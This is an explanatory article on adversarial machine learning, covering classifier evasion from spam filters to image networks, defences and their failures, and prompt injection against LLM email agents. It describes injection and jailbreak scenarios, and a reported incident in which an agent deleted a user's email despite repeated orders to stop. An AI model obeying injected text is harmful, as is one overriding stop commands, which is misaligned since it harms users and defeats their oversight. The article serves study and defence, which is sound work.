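# Adversarial machine learning and the security of goal-directed AI agents

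## Models, agents and the people who attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Early work focused on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Since 2022, much of the work has moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

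Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences are therefore trusted because they seem to work, and a new attack can show at any time that one doesn't work.

### From classifiers to agents

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A spam filter, for example, takes an email represented as a list of numbers, *x*, and returns the probability that the email is spam. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, *θ*, which may be a few dozen numbers or many billions. To set them automatically, the developer collects emails with known labels, *y*, and chooses a loss, *L*, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that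 the classifier gave to the right label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Training then becomes a matter of going downhill. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step against its slope,

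*θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*,

where *η* is the size of the step, and repeats this over many examples until the average loss is low.

The same calculation, with the parameters held fixed, can give the gradient of the loss with respect to the input *x*. This gradient shows which changes to the email or picture would raise the loss fastest. An attacker who knows the parameters can use it to build an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong.

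A language model is a classifier whose input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and whose label is the next token. To write a paragraph, the software samples one token from the probabilities the model returns, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on sample answers and human ratings, which teaches it to follow instructions and decline some requests.

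How the input is assembled matters most for security. A chatbot's developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The software joins these to the user's words and any documents it has fetched, and the model continues the whole as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, and "there is only ever 'next token'".

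Older software has suffered from a related fault. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many classic vulnerabilities to the mixing of data with commands. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same comparison. David C accepts the likeness but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection has a cure. Programmers can pass the user's text to the database through a separate channel, so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such channel, so he doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely. His argument is hard to fault for language models as they are currently designed, and it explains why so much later work tries to limit the damage from successful attacks instead of preventing every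 attack.

An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. For example, an email assistant might be able to read mail, search the user's files and send messages. Suppose the user asks it to find the plumber's invoice and send it to their accountant. The software running the agent gives the model this request, the system prompt and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and what to search for. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then returns a request to send a message with the invoice attached, and the software sends it. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer.

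The model only produces text, and the software acts on that text using the user's password or access token. Permissions, the rules for which tools the software will run and on what, are therefore outside the model, so a programmer can enforce them whatever the model writes. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and past actions that the software can feed back into later sequences.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, separate tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, such as writing a file or sending an email. They rate agents along seven dimensions, including how far the agent relies on untrusted material, how sensitive the data within its reach are and who decides the order of its steps. More freedom on any of these makes an agent more useful and gives attackers more to work with.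 An email assistant sits near the risky end of several: anyone in the world can put text in front of it, it reads private correspondence, and it can send things out. Its behaviour also varies from run to run. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, writes the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution,

*a*ₜ ~ *P*(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁; *θ*),

where *H* is the history so far and *o* the latest thing the agent has observed. One clean run on a given mailbox does not guarantee a second.

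### Threat models

No system is secure against everything, so researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, the paper argues, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters.

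The NIST taxonomy, the usual way to classify attacks, first divides them by the stage at which they take place. During training, an attacker may corrupt the data the model learns from (poisoning) or tamper with the model directly. Once the model is in use, the attacker targets it through its inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues list four goals for an attacker, three from ordinary computer security and one that arises with generative models. An attack on availability stops the email assistant from working, for example by persuading it that it may not use its search tool. An attack on integrity makes it produce what the attacker wants, such as a false summary of a contract. An attack on privacy leaks private mail to a stranger. The fourth goal, misuse, is to get around the owner's restrictions on the system so that it helps with something it should refuse.

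An attacker's capabilities determine which attacks they can attempt. Some attackers control part of the training data, and some can alter the model's parameters, which is easy when a developer has published them. Many can only send queries. For agents, an especially important capability is resource control, Vassilev and colleagues' term for the power to change documents or web pages that the system will take in while it runs. Anyone who knows a user's email address has this capability against that user's email assistant, because they can send messages the assistant will read.

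An attacker's knowledge ranges from full knowledge of the model's parameters, in white-box attacks, to only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, in black-box attacks. Some attackers fall in between, with partial knowledge. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do, but Carlini and colleagues want defenders to test against white-box attackers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a key. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse isn't guaranteed.

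### Three sources of harm

These headings apply only when there is an attacker. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy excluded failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. Ten months later, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered a wider range of risks. It lists attacks on models, deliberately planted backdoors, and the risk that an uncompromised model may threaten security by its own behaviour, for instance through specification gaming, in which the model meets the literal measure of success but defeats the measure's purpose. The notice excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in other guidance.

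Together, the two documents give three ways an agent can do harm: an outsider deceives it, its user misuses it, or it oversteps its instructions with no attacker present. Someone who poisons training data is also an outsider who deceives the agent, but does so during training. The email assistant can fail in all three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

**An outsider deceives the assistant.** In indirect prompt injection, a stranger might send the user an email that tells the assistant to find certain documents and forward them. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's text in the same sequence as the user's request, and may act on it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) states the threat model in its usual form: the attacker can write content that the agent will later retrieve, but cannot alter the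 agent, its system prompt or the user's request, and the agent's tools can be trusted.

The sender is at fault, and the victims are the user and anyone whose messages were in the mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which the planted text also makes the assistant send copies of that text to everyone in the address book. David C compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them.

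Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material, or filter incoming mail for them, but an attacker can keep rephrasing a message. Limits on what the assistant may do are harder to get around. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Nobody would let a random correspondent search their files, so an assistant reading that person's email should not be able to either. Such limits make the assistant less convenient. In an example from *AgentGuardian* (2026), an attacker could extract private files using the same permissions that let an assistant send meeting reminders with documents attached, so removing those permissions would also stop the reminders.

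**The user misuses the assistant.** Now the owner of the mailbox asks for a hundred fraudulent messages, each tailored to its recipient using details in the files. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so the owner looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help anyway. The owner is at fault, and the recipients are harmed. Limiting the assistant's privileges to the owner's does not help, because the owner is entitled to read the files and send the mail. Refusal training, automatic checks on requests and outputs, limits on volume, and action against the account can help. These defenses depend largely on the company that runs the model, because the owner does not want to be protected.

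Results do not carry over between these two cases. *CommandSans* (2025), which proposes a defence against injected instructions, assumes that users have no interest in harming the system and excludes attacks by them. That assumption is fair for the paper's purpose, but it means that even a perfect score would be no evidence that the defence stops fraudulent users.

**The assistant oversteps.** In a real case, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox had set about deleting her email, although she had told it to ask for approval and repeatedly ordered it to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", says that hundreds of emails were deleted and that Yue intervened physically. AI Incident Database's *Incident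 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Yue attributed what happened to context compaction. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and when a long task fills that space, the software replaces the older part of the sequence with a shorter version. She said the instruction to seek approval was lost in this process. She was not sure this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

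Nobody attacked anything, and the user had given a sensible order. If Yue's diagnosis is right, the fault lies mainly in a design that kept a safety rule as a sentence in the model's input, where the software could lose it. The failure harmed the integrity and availability of her own data. A filter for malicious text would have found none, and refusal training does little to prevent an action as ordinary as deleting an email. Better candidates are an approval step that the software enforces before any deletion, a stop button that halts the program instead of adding another message, and a way to undo deletions. In its request for information, NIST asks about approvals for consequential actions and about rollbacks.

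An enforced approval step would also have helped against the stranger's email, which is one reason engineers like controls outside the model. The step would not have stopped the fraudster, who would have approved every message.

### Why the worst case counts

Most of machine learning judges a system by its average. For a classifier *f* that means the expected loss over ordinary inputs, E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], which a tester can estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Security needs a different quantity. Carlini and colleagues write it as

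E[ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ],

where the maximum runs over every altered input *x*′ that the threat model allows, for example every picture within a small distance *ε* of the original. The attacker picks the input, so the attacker gets the maximum. Sampling cannot measure this. A system that fails one time in a billion looks perfect under random testing: a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure. Someone who is looking for the failure may find it in an afternoon.

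An assistant that injected emails rarely deceive on average can still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends three hundred different emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A patient attacker would do better still by testing emails on a private copy of the assistant and sending only the one that worked.

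Testers can't try everything the threat model allows, and if the attacks they do try are weak, the defence looks stronger than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attacker is informative only so far as that attacker would find the failures that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it. If ten attacks each fool a classifier on a different tenth of the images, its accuracy is 90% against any one of them and zero against an attacker who can choose the best one for each image. The same paper also recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

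The standard is harsh because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A theoretical result cited by Vassilev and colleagues gives the standard some support. It holds that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it still leaves the model open to attack. Vassilev and colleagues and David C both conclude that it is necessary to consider how much damage an attack could do as well as how likely it is to succeed. David C recommends that designers assume an attacker has direct control of the assistant's tools, and the NCSC advises organisations to arrange their systems and data flows so that they can tolerate the worst case.

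The argument needs adjusting for the agent that oversteps, because nobody is searching for an input that will make it delete a mailbox. How often it oversteps in ordinary use therefore matters in its own right, and that rate has to be very low. An agent that oversteps once in a million tasks will do so ten times a day if it performs ten million tasks a day. Adversarial testing still helps because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a system that a powerful adversary cannot make misbehave is unlikely to misbehave by chance.

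## Small changes that fool classifiers, 2004 to 2017

### Spam filters

Spammers altered inputs to beat classifiers well before anyone tried it on pictures. Early filters scored the words in a message, and spammers soon learned to pad their emails with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this contest as a two-player game and worked out a best move for each player.

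Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 units when a message gets through and loses 1 unit for each added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss. The spammer's best strategy is to add the lowest-scoring words first until the total falls below the threshold, or to leave the message unchanged if that would take more than 20 words.

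Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before they were altered and all 481 after the spammer added words. They then built a filter that allows for the spammer's strategy. It checks an innocent-looking message by adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into that message. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

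This recovery depends on each side knowing the other's costs and on the spammer knowing the filter's parameters. The contest also failed to settle when Dalvi and colleagues ran it for many rounds. The filter learned that the innocent words the spammer used most now indicated spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

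Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that the spammer has perfect knowledge. In their black-box attack, the attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through and lists the changes that would turn the spam into that message. It then undoes every change it can without the filter blocking the result, and replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where the message still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step remains, the attacker has made at most twice the minimum number of changes. The proof covers linear filters, which give each feature a weight and add the weights up. It assumes that each feature is either present or absent and that all changes count equally.

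They tested the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With 1,000 common English words to choose from, the median attack changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. These medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Sending 10,000 test messages is a lot of work for a single email but adds little to a campaign of millions.

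### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online four years later, moved from linear filters to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Suppose *g*(*x*) is positive when the classifier considers a file malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious file *x*₀ and looks for

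the *x* that minimises *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*max,

where *d* measures how much the attacker has changed. The search takes small steps down the gradient of *g* and pulls back whenever it passes the limit. It keeps going after the score turns negative, because a defender could easily catch a file that only just passes by moving the threshold.

Biggio and colleagues applied this to PDF files, which criminals often use to carry malware. The detectors counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add them. When a linear detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past it. An attacker who did not know the detector's parameters could train a copy, called a surrogate, on only 100 files labelled by the real detector. Attacks designed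 against the copy worked nearly as well on the real detector.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In these detectors the score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient gave the search no direction and it stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective that rewarded files for resembling known harmless ones. This gave the search a slope to follow, and the networks' advantage shrank. The networks had seemed robust largely because the attack was weak, and for years researchers testing defences would continue to mistake weak attacks for evidence of robustness. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, found that gradient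 descent could be very effective even under realistic conditions, and that such methods had overtaken older rules of thumb for making malware look more like ordinary files.

### Image networks

Unsurprisingly, adding words could fool a spam filter that counted words. It was more surprising that small changes could fool image networks. By 2013 these networks recognised objects far better than earlier programs, and most researchers assumed that a network that did well on new photographs would also do well on slightly altered copies of photographs it had just labelled correctly.

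Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption was wrong. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l* of their choice, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network label *x* + *r* as *l* while keeping every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss on the label *l*, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. The method worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, which had made deep learning famous the year before, to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

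Random noise does far less harm than changes chosen to fool a classifier, so ordinary testing had missed these changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that made a small network get every digit wrong. When they instead added random noise more than fifteen times as strong, the network still got 51% of the digits right, though a person could barely read them.

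More puzzlingly, changes made to fool one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes just large enough to make the first network misclassify every image gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%. A network with a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the images with the enlarged changes. Because networks trained on entirely different images shared so many failures, the failures could not be accidents of one training run.

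### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step derived from the behaviour of a linear model.

A linear model computes a score *w*·*x*, the sum of each input value multiplied by its weight. Let the attacker add a change *η* in which no input value moves by more than *ε*. The score then changes by *w*·*η*. To make this as large as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every input that has a negative weight by *ε*, so *η* = *ε*·sign(*w*). Each input now contributes *ε* times the absolute value of its weight. With *n* inputs and a mean absolute weight of *m*, the score moves by

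*w*·*η* = *ε*·Σ|*wᵢ*| = *ε*·*m*·*n*.

A greyscale picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high gives a model 10,000 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each input moves by 0.01, a single pixel changes the score by only about 0.0001, but together the pixels change it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62% and changes the answer. With only 100 inputs, the same step would change the score by 0.01.

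Random changes affect the score much less because they mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, and every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much as in the attack. Each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases, but the attacker chooses the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way.

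A neural network isn't linear, but over a short distance a straight line may approximate its loss *L* well enough:

*L*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *η*·∇*L*(*x*),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input. This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best change is *ε* times the sign of the gradient. The attack is

*x*′ = *x* + *ε*·sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

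Goodfellow and colleagues named their attack the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, about as much work as one training step on that image. Later attacks repeat the step many times and are more effective. One of them, projected gradient descent, became a standard test for defences.

On MNIST with *ε* = 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty. The attack needed a much smaller change on larger colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues got GoogLeNet, a leading image network, to change its label for one photograph with *ε* = 0.007, about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. This fits the formula, since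 a larger picture has more inputs to add up.

### Attacks on models nobody can see inside

The fast gradient sign method needs the model's gradient, so by itself it is a white-box attack. But an example built against one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer, so an attacker without the target's gradient can build the example on their own model and send it to the target.

Biggio and colleagues had done this with a small sample of real files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only a handful of starting images and the labels that the target returned.

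1. The attacker collects a few images of the right kind and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each image, the attacker makes a new one by nudging it in the direction in which the substitute's output changes most, and asks the target to label that too. This spends the queries where they reveal most about the boundaries between the target's classes.
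4. After several rounds of training and nudging, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

For the main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and gave them no access to its design or parameters. The network was about 95% accurate. Starting from 150 test images, they trained a substitute that was 81% accurate and used it to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them at *ε* = 0.3. When they started instead with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples. A substitute doesn't have to be good at the task as long as its decision boundaries are roughly the same as the target's.

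*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and colleagues, found that adversarial examples also transfer between different types of classifier, including neural networks and decision trees. With 800 queries each, the researchers got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs. They had attacked models created for their own account, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for training on a customer's own data. Cloud Vision was a separate product, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The results show that hiding a model's parameters is poor protection, but they don't measure how well such attacks worked against the large image classifiers that companies were selling at the time.

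*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single, nearly invisible pattern to almost any natural photograph will, with high probability, make a given network mislabel it, so an attacker may not need a separate change for each picture.

### Altered objects in front of a camera

All these attacks edited the numbers that went into the model. Papernot and colleagues also altered image files of German traffic signs, though not the signs themselves, and a network trained to recognise 43 kinds of sign got 64% to 69% of them wrong at *ε* = 0.3. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera has to change the object itself, without knowing how far away the camera will be, at what angle or in what light, and precise changes to single pixels may not survive variations in these conditions.

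Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs and took pictures of the prints with a phone (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016). A large fraction still fooled an image network. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). Using full knowledge of the classifier, they searched for one pattern that would work on average over many views of the sign, and confined it to a few rectangles that they could make from black and white stickers. In photographs taken with a stationary camera from a range of distances and angles, the classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. In video from a car driving towards the sign, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

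The stickers are clearly visible, but a driver might take them for graffiti. The target was a research network that only labeled signs, whereas a real car may combine many frames with a map and other sensors. The experiment therefore showed that the attack still works when the viewpoint changes, but not how often it would make a car run a stop sign.

### Rival explanations

Szegedy and colleagues had tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. This pattern would fit a highly irregular function, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that most researchers then thought of deep networks as highly non-linear.

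Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that near-linearity, combined with thousands of inputs, is enough to produce adversarial examples. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. If the argument is right, simple linear classifiers should fail too, and they do. Adversarial examples should also fill broad regions in certain directions, and when the researchers moved an image steadily along the sign of the gradient, the wrong answers did persist over a wide range. The argument also explains why examples that fool one network can fool another, provided that different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task. To test this, they gave examples built on a deep network to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that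 responds only to inputs near a learned centre, the figure was 54.3%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so one can count the boundaries along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The two images lay in different regions, and there were significantly more boundaries in the fast gradient direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. It certainly rules out the strict version, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to the attack. A weaker version survives, because the network's output can bend slightly many times along that line and still rise steadily, which is all that is needed for small changes to thousands of inputs to add up to a large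 effect.

Linearity also doesn't explain why separately trained networks put their weights in the same fragile directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that those directions carry real information about the label. Photographs of cats and dogs may differ in faint patterns that people never notice but that predict the label well, even on new photographs. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so the network uses these patterns. An attacker can then replace a cat's faint patterns with a dog's without visibly changing the cat.

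Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose a new class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the labels looked wrong, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 44%. It could only have learned the right answers from the small alterations. If those had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

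The experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain predictive features, but not that all of them do. In a reply also published in 2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned nothing useful. It is also unclear how alien the features are. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same image. This cancelled out the noise peculiar to each network and revealed shapes that people could recognise, including the outline of a frog. The paper adds that other factors may still contribute.

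The two main accounts conflict less than the debate suggests. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, and predictive features explain why the changes work in certain directions and why other networks respond to them. Neither covers every case, and researchers have not settled on one theory. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still attributes transfer to changes that align with a model's weights and to the model's complexity, which partly matches the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave eleven years earlier.

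### Current models

AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the small digit networks are now outdated, and their error rates are a poor guide to the systems in use today. But the weakness has persisted. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* lists demonstrations of it on programs that locate objects, track them through video or recognise speech.

Small changes to pictures also fool multimodal models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text. These models use an image network to convert a picture into numbers, and an attacker can target that step. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues altered pictures so that several publicly available image networks represented them like a different, chosen picture. They then sent the altered pictures to commercial models whose parameters they could not see. OpenAI's GPT-4.5,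 GPT-4o and o1 described the chosen picture's content instead of the real one in more than 90% of cases. The changes were larger than Szegedy's, at up to 16 of 256 brightness levels per pixel, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones need to be tested separately. But Papernot and colleagues had used the same method against MetaMind, with a substitute network they trained themselves instead of public ones, and it still worked after a decade of larger models and more training data.

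## Defences against altered inputs and how they were tested, 2015 to today

After 2013, many researchers tried to build networks that small changes to an image could not fool. Most of the early defences failed, usually because they stopped the attacks that existed at the time but did not eliminate the adversarial examples.

### Defensive distillation

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues, who also devised the substitute-network attack, proposed a defence called defensive distillation. It changes the last step of a classifier, in which the network turns a score *zᵢ* for each label into a probability:

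*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

1. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. That network gives every training image a full set of probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one", instead of a single label.
3. The developer trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
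4. Before using the second network, the developer sets its temperature back to 1.

Researchers hoped that the softer labels used in defensive distillation would keep a network from fitting its training images too closely and so remove its blind spots. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and made a distilled network misread 96.4% of images as a wrong digit they had chosen.

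Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains what had gone wrong. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, to compensate for the division by *T*. The scores stay large when the developer sets *T* back to 1. Suppose an ordinary network scores an image 5 for "seven" and 3 for "one". It gives "seven" a probability of 88%, and a small change to the image shifts that figure slightly. With scores of 500 and 300, the probability of "one" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it never leaves the starting image. Dividing the scores by *T* again restored the gradient for one of the older attacks, but the same repair did not work for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

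Their own attack avoids the problem by using the scores instead of the probabilities. For a chosen wrong label *t*, it looks for the change *δ* that minimises

‖*δ*‖ + *c*·*f*(*x* + *δ*), where *f* = max(largest other score − *zₜ*, 0).

The term *f* reaches zero once no other label scores higher than *t*. The constant *c* weights success against the size of the change, and the attacker searches for the smallest *c* that works. Carlini and Wagner built a version of the attack for each of three common measures of size: the number of altered pixels (L₀), the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L₂), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). All three versions succeeded on every image tried against distilled networks. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger, raising the average L₂ distance on handwritten digits from 1.76 to 2.2.

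*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several weak defences used together were not significantly harder to beat than each one alone, if the attacker knew about the combination.

### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, without exceeding the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

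Researchers developed a way around each kind of obstacle. Some defences passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Since the picture comes out looking much the same, the attacker can run the step as usual but calculate the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its inventors had dismissed a broad attack of this sort as "computationally impossible", but it cut the defence's accuracy from the 32.8% they had reported to zero.

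One defence, which replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, made networks easier to attack than training on adversarial examples alone. Its inventors combined the encoding with that training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. A later attack reduced this to 30%, while a similar network trained on adversarial examples without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

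The paper lists signs of a hidden gradient: a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, one large step does better than many small ones, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so if some attempts still fail, the attack is faulty.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none of the papers that proposed defences in 2017 included such a test, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques.

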